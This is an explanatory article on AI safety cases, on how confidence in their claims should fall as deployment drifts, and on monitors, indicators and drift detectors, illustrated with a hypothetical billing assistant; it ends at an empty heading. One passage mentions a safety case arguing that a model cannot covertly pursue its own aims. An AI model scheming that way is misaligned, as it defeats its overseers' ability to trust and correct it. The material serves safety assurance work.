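# How Confidence in an AI Safety Argument Should Decay as Deployment Drifts

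## What a safety argument claims and how deployment departs from it

A safety case, or safety argument, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and offshore platforms, usually to satisfy a regulator or a company's board before a large decision such as opening a plant. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal start of the practice to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that it spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on the older habit of checking a design against fixed rules. Developers of general-purpose AI have since adopted it, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their published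 safety policies.

A developer usually writes a safety argument before release, about the system as tested and the users it was expected to have. Both change after release. The original evidence is then less relevant to the deployed system, and anyone who still relies on the argument has to judge how much less relevant it is.

### Claim, argument, evidence

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, and an argument as the rule that connects them. A customer-support assistant makes a convenient example. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, describes one that reads a summary of the customer's account and the company's policy documents, answers billing questions and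 can recommend passing a dispute to a human, but cannot change anything in the account. A short argument about it might run:

- Claim: the assistant fails seriously in fewer than 2.5% of billing disputes.
- Argument: test conversations that mirror real disputes show how often it will fail in use, provided that customers, conditions, assistant and grading stay as they were.
- Evidence: expert reviewers found 36 serious failures in 2,000 test conversations.

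A serious failure here means materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account information, or a false report that the dispute is settled. The threshold and severity scale are hypothetical and come from Zhao; the test results are invented to go with them. Everything after "provided that" is an assumption, and deployment weakens the claim by departing from these assumptions. The claim is also too narrow for a full safety case. Zhao treats it as a claim about reliability and warns that a low average failure rate does not establish safety without a separate analysis of what harm the failures could cause and who might deliberately provoke them.

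### Confidence is not risk

The 2.5% figure describes the assistant, as does risk, which Feakins and colleagues define as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Confidence is the assessor's degree of belief that the claim is true. An assessor can therefore be almost certain that a system is dangerous, or very unsure about one that is in fact harmless.

Zhao gives figures that pull the two apart. Suppose that testing puts the rate of serious failure at 1.8%, with a 95% upper confidence bound (roughly, the highest rate that the data leave plausible) of 2.9%. The acceptance rule requires the bound, and not merely the estimate, to lie below 2.5%, so the evidence does not support release. Twelve failures in 667 independent conversations would produce about these numbers. Thirty-six failures in 2,000 give the same estimate of 1.8%, but the bound drops to about 2.4% and the claim passes.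 The assistant is no better for it; the assessor simply knows more. If many of the 2,000 conversations came from the same few customers, the assessor knows less than the count suggests. (Strictly, the 95% describes how often the statistical procedure succeeds over many repetitions and is not itself a degree of belief, but it serves to show the difference.)

Two ways of scoring confidence are relevant here. Baconian, or eliminative, scoring lists specific reasons for doubting a claim and counts how many the evidence has ruled out, giving a score such as "7 out of 10". This score is not a probability, and it leaves out any doubt that nobody thought to list. Bayesian scoring expresses confidence as a probability and revises it by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. It allows exact calculation, but the assessor has to defend a starting belief.

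### Four sources of drift

Drift is any change after assessment that may make old evidence less relevant. A formula that Zhao takes from traditional software testing shows where it can enter. In the simplest case the probability of a dangerous failure on the next request is

$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,O(x, f(x))$$

Here x is a kind of request, P(x) is how often it occurs, and f(x) is the system's response. O is the oracle, the human or automated procedure for deciding whether an output was a failure; it equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If testers measured p last spring, their result is for the P, f and O in use at that time.

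**The mix of users and requests.** Suppose the assistant fails in 1% of simple disputes and 9% of disputes over cancelled contracts. If one dispute in ten is over a cancelled contract, the overall failure rate is 1.8%. If the company then raises its prices and contract disputes grow to three in ten, the rate rises to 3.4%, even though the assistant has not changed. Gaps between tasks can be much wider. Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's older model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another, so its apparent reliability depended largely on the assumed mix of the two. New users can also bring requests that no test covered. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, by Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, gives the example of a speech recogniser trained on adult voices, whose safety argument offers no assurance once a child speaks to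 it.

**The operating conditions.** Zhao groups relevant conditions with the requests, but they merit separate attention because a log of requests may not reveal that they have changed. Suppose the human team that handles escalated disputes stops working at weekends. The assistant's error rate may not change, but any wider claim that customers come to no serious harm relied on somebody reading the escalations. Changes like this are often deliberate and look harmless at the time. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, imagine an airport where aircraft steer themselves along the runway by camera. To move more traffic in good weather, operators let the aircraft stray a little further from the centreline, or delay the moment at which the automatic steering disengages. No accident follows, so nobody perceives a violation, and operators reduce the margin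 again. Denney and Pai use the established term "practical drift" for this gradual departure from the approved level of risk. It can continue through months without an accident, so those months alone don't establish that the risk is still at the approved level.

**The system itself** can change. For the assistant, the system includes the model's weights, the standing instructions in its prompt, the documents it retrieves, its tools, its filters and the routing that sends a request to one model or another. The plainest example of a change is a supplier replacing the underlying model overnight. Lee and colleagues identify this as a break with older practice, because aircraft software stays frozen after certification, whereas a company that builds on somebody else's model may get no notice of an update. A small change may not have a small effect, either. Picardi and colleagues observe that developers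 may be unable to predict how even slight changes in training data will alter a model's performance.

**The oracle.** Suppose the company replaces its expert reviewers with a language model that grades conversations more leniently. The recorded failure rate falls from 1.8% to 1.2%, even though customers receive the same service. A stricter grader would cause a false alarm. Unlike the other kinds of drift, oracle drift can hide the rest. If the assistant gets worse while the grader becomes more lenient, the recorded failure rate may stay the same. Automated graders have known weaknesses, such as favoring long answers and their own output. People are imperfect graders too; Zhao cites research in which participants overlooked some errors in models' answers, particularly on hard questions.

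### Why confidence should fall at all

Corrosion alone makes a bridge's inspection certificate less reliable each month. Software, as Zhao puts it, "does not wear out in the same sense." A fault in a frozen, deterministic program produces the same failure whenever the same input meets the same internal state. Language models add randomness to their answers, but this is not a form of ageing. If the assistant, its customers, its conditions and its graders could all be held fixed, five-year-old test results would be as informative as yesterday's.

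The uncertainty comes from the assessor not knowing which inputs trigger failures or which inputs will arrive. Zhao describes a study of nine large IBM software products, which found that about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use on average. That rate depends on how the software is used, so a fault that is practically harmless under one pattern of use might cause a failure every week for customers with another.

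Elapsed time therefore matters only as a sign of changes that nobody has observed. It is still useful because some changes are hard to see from inside the company, such as a supplier's silent update or a trick for misleading the assistant that spreads among its users. The sketch of an AI safety case by Buhl and colleagues uses time in this way. It includes a margin for one year of expected improvement in prompting and in scaffolding (the software built around a model), and requires a new safety case once that margin is used up. Such improvements change what people can get out of the model even if its weights stay the same. Methods that discount evidence by its age rest on the same reasoning, and elapsed time adds little where the changes can be observed directly.

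Confidence in the claim therefore need not fall over time. If an unchanged assistant serves the same kinds of customers for a quarter under close monitoring, without serious failures, that is new evidence for the claim and should raise confidence. Without monitoring, the same quarter adds no evidence and leaves more time for unseen changes.

### False claims and unsupported claims

If the supplier replaces the model and nobody has yet repeated the tests, the claim that serious failures stay below 2.5% loses support, because the 2,000 graded conversations came from the old model. The claim may still be true, since the new model may well be better. But if reviewers grade 1,000 recent conversations, chosen at random, and find 60 serious failures, that is strong evidence that the claim is false.

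A false claim is a reason to restrict or repair the system, while an unsupported claim is a reason to gather evidence. Picardi and colleagues keep to this distinction when they write that a retrained model "can no longer be assured" to meet its safety requirements, rather than that it fails to meet them. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that sorts the claims in a safety case into valid, invalid and uncertain after each change. A single argument can contain both false and unsupported claims. In the airport example, the claim that aircraft always stay within the approved distance of the centreline becomes false as soon as operators relax the limit. The claim that aircraft do not leave the runway may still be true, but it has lost one of its supports.

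Buhl and colleagues treat a system as unsafe unless there is a convincing argument that it is safe. Under that rule, a lapse in the argument's support is enough reason to withdraw permission to deploy, even if no one has shown that the system is dangerous. However, Picardi and colleagues report that current practice requires a complete new assessment after every retraining. The expense may lead developers to delay updates that would have made the system safer. Much of the work on decaying confidence tries to find an option between ignoring a change and repeating the whole assessment.

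### From static to dynamic safety cases

Engineers knew long before modern AI that safety cases go out of date. Kelly and McDermid noted in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* that new regulations, new evidence and design changes can challenge a case during a system's life, and that many engineers had no methodical way to trace the consequences. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) proposed the more ambitious idea of a dynamic safety case, whose claims are linked to operating data and revised throughout the system's life. They used an example from aviation.

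*Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, Habli's slides based on the paper, sets out their scheme as a cycle of four steps. Engineers identify where the argument is uncertain, monitor quantities that bear on each uncertainty, analyse the data to update confidence in the affected claims, and respond. Some responses follow rules written in advance. For example, if air traffic grows denser than the argument assumed, one rule removes the branch that depended on that assumption. If confidence in a claim falls below a threshold, another rule requires an engineer to inspect the evidence. This departs from an older attitude, summarised in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), that an argument was invalid from the beginning if it needs updating once the system is in operation. That is sometimes true, but an assumption can also be true on the day of approval and become false later.

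Machine learning made the idea more pressing. The self-steering aircraft relies on a neural network trained in clear and overcast weather, and Denney and colleagues show it encountering shadows, an obscured centreline and a runway intersection with no centreline. Their monitoring forecasts how likely the aircraft is to stray too far and flags unfamiliar images as they arrive. Lee and colleagues credit Cârlan and colleagues with the move to dynamic safety cases for general-purpose AI, which tie claims to live measurements called safety performance indicators.

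Much of the writing on general-purpose AI still centres on the decision to release. Feakins and colleagues criticise this focus because safety cases in other industries run from the start of development to decommissioning. Their criticism of the emphasis is fair, though Buhl and colleagues do mention cases that developers keep under review throughout a system's life. A focus on release can overlook abilities that developers may add later. For example, Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that some of the abilities whose absence the argument relied on, such as the model's awareness of its own situation, are also useful in a product, so the developer would be working to add them. It also calls for the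 argument to specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

The need to look for such observations is much more settled than how far each one should change confidence. Habli's slides suggest Bayesian reasoning for the analysis step, but with a question mark after it. Eleven years after the original paper, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still lists principled rules for how evidence should evolve as something researchers have yet to develop. In *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases*, Diemert (2026) writes that one limitation of existing quantitative methods is that they cannot reflect the dynamic parts of a case.

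## Stating the claim, its conditions and the measurements that test them

An assessor can recognise that a claim has lapsed only if the claim includes the conditions it depends on. "The assistant is reliable" can't lapse in any definite way, because no particular event contradicts it. Zhao's proposed rule for the customer-support assistant requires the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on serious failures per conversation to stay below 2.5%. An assessor can tell when this claim has lapsed because it covers a named version and one kind of conversation, for a stated period and within stated limits on change.

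### How much testing the claim needs

The shortest test that can satisfy this rule is one without any failures. An assistant that failed seriously in exactly 2.5% of conversations would get through n independent conversations cleanly with probability 0.975 to the power n:

$$0.975^{118} \approx 0.0504, \qquad 0.975^{119} \approx 0.0491$$

If the serious-failure rate were 2.5%, the probability of seeing no failures would first drop below 5% at 119 conversations, and a higher rate would make that probability lower still. So 119 conversations without a serious failure put the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate just under 2.5%. If one serious failure occurs, reaching the same bound takes 188 conversations.

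An assistant with a true failure rate of 1.8% satisfies the claim, but it would complete 119 conversations without a serious failure only about 12% of the time. The company may then be tempted to repeat the test until the assistant passes. An assistant that fails in exactly 2.5% of conversations has roughly a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests, so the company has to fix the test plan in advance, including the number of attempts.

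The calculation also treats the conversations as independent. Suppose they came from 17 customers with seven conversations each, and the assistant handles each customer's account either correctly every time or incorrectly every time. The test then contains only 17 independent observations, and the upper bound is about 16%.

A sample of 119 conversations is also weak evidence if it is unrepresentative. Once a price rise has brought more contract disputes and pushed the assistant's overall failure rate to 3.4%, a representative sample of that size would contain no failures less than 2% of the time. If the sample contained only simple disputes, where the failure rate is 1%, it would show no failures 30% of the time. Statistical weighting can correct for too few contract disputes in a sample, but, as Zhao points out, it can't correct for having none.

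### What the claim must fix

Written out in full, the claim might read as follows. The version numbers and limits are invented.

> For residential customers whose disputes follow billing profile 3, release 12 of the assistant fails seriously in fewer than 2.5% of billing-dispute conversations, as judged under grading procedure 5. This claim applies for six months from assessment. It lapses earlier if contract disputes exceed 12% of the total, if the human escalation team reduces its hours, or if anyone changes the release or the grading procedure.

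"Billing profile 3" describes the user population. It is an operational profile, a dated record of the kinds of request these customers make and how often each occurs. Frequencies alone may not be enough, because customers can word the same dispute in many ways. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of Meta's older model LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. The profile therefore also needs to describe how customers write, or at least include a sampling method that captures it.

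The unit of assessment is one conversation, so the claim must include rules for when a conversation ends and how to score each ending. In Zhao's example, a conversation ends with an adequate answer, an escalation, the customer giving up or a preset limit on length. The scoring rules can determine whether the claim holds. Suppose the customer gave up in 300 of the 2,000 test conversations, and none of these counted as a serious failure. If the assessor leaves them out, the 36 serious failures are out of 1,700 conversations. The estimate rises from 1.8% to 2.1% and the upper bound from 2.4% to about 2.8%, so the claim fails even though the transcripts are the same.

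The definition of failure needs similar care. "Materially wrong advice" could include a two-dollar error or only a two-hundred-dollar one, so Zhao asks for worked examples of each level of severity. Zhao still considers it an open research question whether independent assessors would apply such a definition in the same way. If they wouldn't, their failure rates may differ only because they counted different errors as failures.

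The system version has to cover every component that can change an answer. For components the company holds as files, a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from a file's contents) identifies the version exactly. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, by Xiaofei Zhao (2026), attaches such a hash to each safety assertion, along with the metric, the result, a link to the test logs and the conditions under which the result applies. An automated release process can then block a component whose assertions don't meet the company's policy.

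A company can't hash a model that it reaches only through a supplier's interface. In March 2023, developers who used OpenAI's GPT-4 this way noticed changes in how it followed instructions and wrote code, although OpenAI had announced no update. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), complaints on developer forums revealed the change about a week after it began, and no monitoring alert had fired. Error-rate monitors would not catch such a change, so the paper recommends comparing the length and meaning of outputs with a baseline. The company could send the assistant the same set of test questions every day and treat a marked change in its answers as a new version until the supplier explains it.

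The oracle version covers the grading rubric, the people who apply it and any automated grader. A company that keeps a set of conversations with carefully audited grades can run each new grader on them before relying on it. Because the conversations are the same, any difference in the failure count comes from the grader.

The validity window guards against changes that nobody has noticed, and the change limits cover those that the company can observe. Some limits follow from the test results. Suppose that the 2,000 test conversations included 200 contract disputes with 18 serious failures, or 9%, and 1,800 simple disputes with another 18, or 1%. If these rates were exact, the overall rate would reach 2.5% when contract disputes made up 18.75% of the total. But with only 200 contract disputes tested, their true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 13%. That would lower the limit to 12.5%,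 which is why the limit in the claim is 12%.

### Which evidence depends on which assumption

A change rarely damages all the evidence in the same way. The table sets out the main assumptions behind the assistant's claim.

| Assumption | Evidence that rests on it | Change that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of disputes follows billing profile 3 | The overall failure rate | A price rise that brings more contract disputes; an extension to business customers |
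| Customers word their disputes as they did in the tests | The failure rate for each kind of dispute | A new voice channel; support for another language |
| Conversations are independent | The upper confidence bound | One billing error that causes hundreds of disputes; memory that persists between conversations |
| Every component belongs to release 12 | All the test results | A supplier's update; an edited prompt; a new filter |
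| The policy documents are current | The grades for billing advice | A new refund policy, with the old document still in the search index |
| Graders apply procedure 5 accurately | Every count of failures | A new automated grader; new reviewers without the same training |
| A human reads each escalation promptly | The decision to score escalation as an acceptable ending | An end to weekend cover; a growing backlog |

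If conversations turn out to be related, the estimate of 1.8% may still be sound, but the bound is too low. If the grader was too lenient, the company can grade the old transcripts again. Regrading doesn't help after a supplier replaces the model, because the transcripts record the old model's answers.

The last row is easy to leave out because it concerns people outside the software. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical systems, ties every claim to a configuration, a set of tasks, an environment and an "authority structure". The conditions under which a claim was accepted include who can intervene and how quickly.

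### Safety performance indicators

Conditions of this kind are useful only if somebody checks them. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires developers to check them with safety performance indicators (SPIs). *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) defines an SPI as an observed metric with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. A reading on the wrong side of the threshold is a violation and counts against the claim.

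This is narrower than the everyday sense of a safety metric. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) excludes the smoothness of a car's cornering, which matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes. Even the rate at which a camera misses objects is not an SPI until someone works out how many misses the rest of the vehicle can tolerate. Likewise, the assistant's average customer rating is not an SPI, but the number of serious failures in a random weekly sample becomes one when the company sets a threshold for it and links it to the 2.5% claim.

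The definition treats a violation as proof that the claim is false, whereas Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can be false while all its SPIs remain within their thresholds. Treating a violation as proof needs care when the claim is statistical. The 2021 definition includes the example of a vehicle fleet whose safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident may be the one allowed, and only the record of the whole fleet can show whether there are too many.

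The assistant's claim also permits some serious failures, so the threshold has to allow for chance variation. Suppose that experts grade 200 randomly chosen conversations a week and the company sets the threshold at ten serious failures. If the true failure rate is the permitted 2.5%, the sample will reach the threshold in about 3% of weeks. If the rate has risen to 5%, it will do so in only a little more than half of weeks. A lower threshold would detect the increase sooner but cause more false alarms. The company can avoid this trade-off only by grading more conversations or combining several weeks of results.

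SPIs can be lagging or leading. A lagging indicator counts failures or harm that have already happened, such as complaints that the company has upheld. A leading indicator measures something that tends to come before harm, such as the share of conversations in which the assistant finds no current policy document. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators on their own, because they can reveal a problem too late. For example, a customer who receives wrong billing advice may not discover it until the next bill, and by then the assistant may have repeated the advice to hundreds of others.

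But a leading indicator is useful only if it predicts failures. UL 4600 highly recommends that developers compare the predictions from their leading metrics with the later results from their lagging ones. Ratiu and colleagues propose automating part of this comparison with "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators themselves. One meta-SPI raises an alarm when the whole system causes a loss even though no indicator lower in the argument was violated. If customers report disclosures of private data while every leading indicator looks normal, the company has chosen the wrong indicators. The proposal is early work and includes no results from a deployed fleet.

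Indicators differ in timing too. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes indicators that produce a steady stream of readings from those that change only after an event, such as a software release, and those that engineers review at long intervals. The method uses the first kind to recalculate confidence in a claim automatically. Whatever the timing, UL 4600 requires each reading to carry the version of the component it came from. Without that record, readings from release 12 could be counted towards release 13 and make it look safer or less safe than it is.

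### Deriving monitors from challenges to the argument

The standard does not specify how to choose indicators. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) start from the safety argument, whereas companies often start from data they already log, which for the assistant would be response times and customer ratings. For each element of the argument, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy ask what could happen in operation to defeat it and record each answer as a challenge. They then identify the evidence that would make each challenge valid. For each piece of evidence, they specify what to monitor, how to judge it and what reading should trigger a response.

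The example is the part of a self-driving car that detects objects. One claim is that tests have shown it to meet its safety requirement. A possible challenge is that it performs worse on the road, so a monitor counts missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet and triggers when the rate is 10% higher than in testing. Another challenge is that the car no longer runs the software that engineers assessed, so any unapproved version number is also a trigger. Several monitors are procedures rather than sensors. Engineers check bug reports, operators' incident reports and the date of the last camera calibration, which must be within the past six months.

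Applying the method to the assistant identifies monitors that a dashboard of customer ratings would not include. One challenge to the claim that an escalation is an acceptable ending is that nobody may be reading the escalations. A queue of unopened cases would be evidence of this, so the company should monitor how long each case waits. A challenge to the test results is that the assistant may now rely on outdated policies, so the company should compare the documents in the search index with those in force.

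Some challenges are hard to monitor because nobody knows the right answer at the time. Picardi and colleagues suggest using context instead. For example, if a car on a British motorway reports a 30 mph sign, its location alone makes an error likely. The assistant can be checked in a similar way. It cannot change accounts, so whenever it tells a customer that a refund has gone through, a simple program can look for the refund in the account records. This would catch many false reports of settlement without an expert, but it would do little to detect bad advice.

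In Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method, engineers respond to a trigger by tracing which branches of the argument it affects, then either rebut the challenge or act on it. They might rebut it by showing that a second sensor still detects the pedestrians the first one misses, or that the readings came from freak weather. Otherwise the operator restricts the system's use and, in an extreme case, withdraws the whole fleet. Engineers add each rebuttal to the argument, where a later reviewer can see how many warnings they have explained away.

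The 10% trigger would work badly for the assistant. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy chose it because the detector had comfortably exceeded its requirement in testing, so a rate 10% higher would still be acceptable and would give early warning. For the assistant, 10% above 1.8% is just under 2%, or four failures in a weekly sample of 200. An unchanged assistant would reach four failures in almost half of all weeks. A trigger has to account for the sample size as well as the safety margin.

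The method's main advantage is that each monitor has a stated reason, and a reviewer can look for parts of the argument that no monitor covers. It still depends on engineers thinking of the right challenges, and its creators had not yet tested how well the resulting monitors work in operation.

### A claim that survives updates

The claim about release 12 says nothing about release 13. A company that updates its assistant every few weeks needs a way to carry the argument forward, and Lee and colleagues offer a template for this, which they call the continuous-evolution pattern. Its top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe" after a particular update. Three arguments support it:

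- The update went through a formal change-control procedure, with a means of reversing it.
- The new version shows no statistically significant decline on safety tests compared with the previous version or another reference system.
- The SPIs remain within bounds that the company declared beforehand.

The company also keeps a record of who approved the revised safety case, and it dates the evidence and links it to earlier versions.

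The template calls for a new claim with each update, which is better than letting the old one carry over by default. But the second argument is weak as worded. Suppose release 13 fails seriously in six of 200 test conversations. That is 3%, compared with 1.8% for release 12, and the difference is not statistically significant because the new test is so small. Yet the upper bound for release 13 is nearly 6%, far above the limit. A small enough test will almost never find a significant decline. Another template by Lee and colleagues has a better rule, which requires evidence that the new system is worse by no more than a stated margin.

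Comparing each release with the previous version also lets small losses accumulate. Five updates that each add 0.2 percentage points would raise the failure rate from 1.8% to 2.8%, yet no single update might look alarming. The company can prevent this by comparing each release with the one it originally assessed and applying the 2.5% limit to every release.

### What input-drift detectors can and cannot detect

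Expert grading is slow and expensive, so many companies monitor requests as well, or instead. An input-drift detector compares recent requests with a reference set, such as the test conversations, and raises an alarm when they differ by more than a threshold. It needs no grades and can work at very large scale. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a detector that analyses structured descriptions of requests instead of their text, in a service with hundreds of millions of users.

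Such a detector monitors P, the term for the frequency of each kind of request in the formula for the probability of failure. P changes in practice. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied a million real requests to OpenAI's models and found substantial differences over time, between groups of users and, above all, between regions. They also trained small models on requests from one period, group or region and tested them on requests from another. On average, these models lost 73% of head-to-head comparisons with models trained on requests from the period, group or region used for testing.

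The 73% figure means that, in GPT-4o's judgement, a model trained for the new users would usually have served them better. It doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 73%, or even that the first models became worse. The result gives a company with a small specialised model good reason to watch for drift, but it can't be used to estimate how many additional serious failures to expect.

Many shifts do no harm. Customers may start writing shorter messages because the company has released a phone app, and the assistant may answer them just as well. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every drift test gave a highly significant result, but none of the changes mattered in practice. With enough data, a statistical test will detect differences too small to matter.

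Small samples also cause false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five common detectors on census data for a simulated 30 days in which nothing changed. The population stability index, popular in credit scoring, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, and on fewer than two days on average with 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of one variable in two samples, almost never raised a false alarm and still caught most of the largest shifts. Another detector raised few false alarms but missed nearly every real shift. Singh also reports that a standard correction for running many tests reduces false alarms, but the paper's detailed counts are identical with and without it. The data had 14 tidy columns, so the result for 200 records may not carry over to free-form conversation.

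An alarm from an input-drift detector is therefore evidence against one assumption, that the test conversations still resemble those in deployment. It weakens support for the 2.5% claim but does not show that the claim is false.

Failures can also rise without triggering the detector. Suppose the company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, but the old policy document remains in the search index. Customers ask the same questions and the assistant gives the same answers, but the answers are now wrong. A supplier's update can have a similar effect, since it changes the responses and not the requests. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* cites benchmark tests in which detectors without access to correct answers missed changes in the relation between inputs and correct outputs unless the inputs also shifted.

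A harmful change in the inputs may be too small to notice. If one conversation in a hundred starts to involve a trick that always defeats the assistant, the failure rate rises from 1.8% to about 2.8% and the claim becomes false. In a daily batch of 200 requests, only two would look unusual.

Researchers have tried to make detectors respond only to harmful shifts. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes one that provably raises few false alarms when a shift does not reduce performance. This addresses the phone-app problem but not the outdated refund policy. In the refund case, a monitor that reads only requests and answers receives the same data as before, so no refinement of the method could detect the problem.

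The alternative is to estimate the failure rate directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reduces the number of expert grades this requires by combining a small number of human labels with many produced by a model. Suppose an automated grader finds serious failures in 1.2% of 20,000 conversations. Experts regrade a random 2,000 of them and find 36 serious failures where the grader found 24. The company can then correct the overall estimate from 1.2% to about 1.8%. The more closely the grader agrees with the experts, the less uncertainty the correction adds. In the paper's experiments on question answering, the method raised alarms sooner on average, and more accurate labelling models gave tighter bounds. Experts have to keep grading new conversations, though, because the correction is reliable only while the grader keeps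 making the same mistakes.

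## Scoring confidence by counting eliminated doubts

When monitoring shows that one of the claim's conditions no longer holds, the assessor has to work out how much confidence is left. One way is to use a Baconian score, the number of doubts the evidence has ruled out. The score comes from eliminative induction, an older method of reasoning.

### From Bacon to safety cases

Francis Bacon argued in 1620 that scientists learn little by collecting cases that agree with a general rule, and more by testing the rule in circumstances that might show it to be false. *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016), written for NASA, describes how the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen turned this idea into a system of grades. Cohen's example is Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can distinguish colours. The bees returned to a source of sugar on blue cardboard,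 but they might have recognised its smell or shape, so von Frisch varied those too.

In Cohen's system, each field of research has its own list of such variables, starting with those most likely to overturn a hypothesis. The first test varies the first variable, the second test varies the first two, and so on. A hypothesis has grade i|n if the i-th of n tests is the last one it passes.

Repeating a test can't raise the grade. Another 2,000 conversations with the same kinds of customers would give the company a more precise failure rate for those customers, but no new information about how the assistant serves anyone else.

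Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), adapted the method to engineering. They list defeaters instead of variables. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the inference between them. They also replace Cohen's grade with a count. If an assessor has identified y doubts and eliminated x of them, the score is written x|y and read "x out of y", though they warn that it is not a fraction.

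Their example is the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that its markings are unambiguous, and the evidence is an expert review and logs without user errors. They identify six doubts and eliminate four, for a score of 4|6. The two remaining doubts are whether the people who tried the keypad were typical users and whether they used it in typical conditions. Deployment raises the same two doubts about almost any system.

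### Three kinds of defeater

Goodenough and colleagues classify defeaters by the part of the argument they affect:

- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. For the customer-support assistant, it could be a random sample of 1,000 recent conversations with 60 serious failures.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. The reviewers who graded the 2,000 test conversations may have overlooked serious failures.
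- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but casts doubt on the step from evidence to claim. The grades may be correct, but the company now serves customers unlike those in the test.

Drift produces many undercutting defeaters, because old results usually remain accurate about the old conditions. The boundaries between the types are not sharp, however. Goodenough and colleagues treat a review of an outdated design as an undermining defeater, while Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, treat evidence from a previous version of a system as a case of undercutting. The label matters little as long as somebody lists the doubt. The three types are mainly useful for prompting the assessor to question every claim, piece of evidence and inference.

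### A takeover and a new document index

Suppose the company buys a rival and takes over its residential customers, who now account for a fifth of all billing disputes. The company also rebuilds the assistant's document index to include the rival's policies, and wants the 2.5% claim to cover all its customers. The table tracks the doubts about that claim.

| Doubt | At assessment | After the takeover | After new tests |
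|---|---|---|---|
| The test customers were unlike the real ones | Settled | Reopened | Settled |
| The tests used a different version of the assistant or its documents | Settled | Reopened | Settled |
| The index contains policies no longer in force | Settled | Settled | Settled |
| Too many conversations came from the same customers | Settled | Settled | Settled |
| Graders overlooked serious failures | Settled | Settled | Settled |
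| Conversations that customers abandoned concealed failures | Settled | Settled | Settled |
| The company repeated the test until the assistant passed | Settled | Settled | Settled |
| Nobody reads the escalations promptly | Settled | Settled | Settled |
| The supplier may change the model without notice | Open | Open | Open |
| Customers may share a trick that no test included | Open | Open | Open |
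| The assistant may apply one company's policies to the other's customers | Not listed | Open | Settled |
| Graders may not know the rival's contracts well enough to recognise wrong advice | Not listed | Open | Open |

The case starts at 8|10. The new customers reopen the first doubt, and the new index reopens the second. These changes also introduce two doubts that could not have arisen before, so the score becomes 6|12. The doubt about outdated policies stays settled because the company checks the index daily against the policies in force. New tests that use the new index and include the rival's customers then settle three doubts, which raises the score to 9|12.

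An assessor could use the score to argue that 9|12 is either better or worse than 8|10. The company has settled nine doubts instead of eight, but three are open instead of two. If the scores are read as fractions, despite the warning against doing so, they also fall from 80% to 75%.

To decide, the assessor has to look at the open doubts. In the table, the one left over from the takeover is whether the graders can recognise wrong advice about the rival's contracts. The same graders scored the new tests, so if they can't, the new results are suspect too. Suppose the assistant still fails seriously in 1.8% of the original customers' disputes. The claim would then be false if the assistant failed seriously in more than 5.3% of the new customers' disputes, and the graders might not notice.

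Now suppose the company has trained and checked its graders, and the remaining doubt is whether the assistant confuses the two sets of policies. The two sets differ only in the fee for paper bills, which comes up in one dispute in 1,000. Even if the assistant got all of those disputes wrong, the overall failure rate would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points. The score is still 9|12, but the case is much stronger.

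A score can also fall without any drift. If a careful reviewer notices two doubts that applied from the beginning, 8|10 becomes 8|12, even though the assistant and the evidence haven't changed. A company that never looks for new doubts can keep its 8|10 through any number of changes.

### The case for listing doubts

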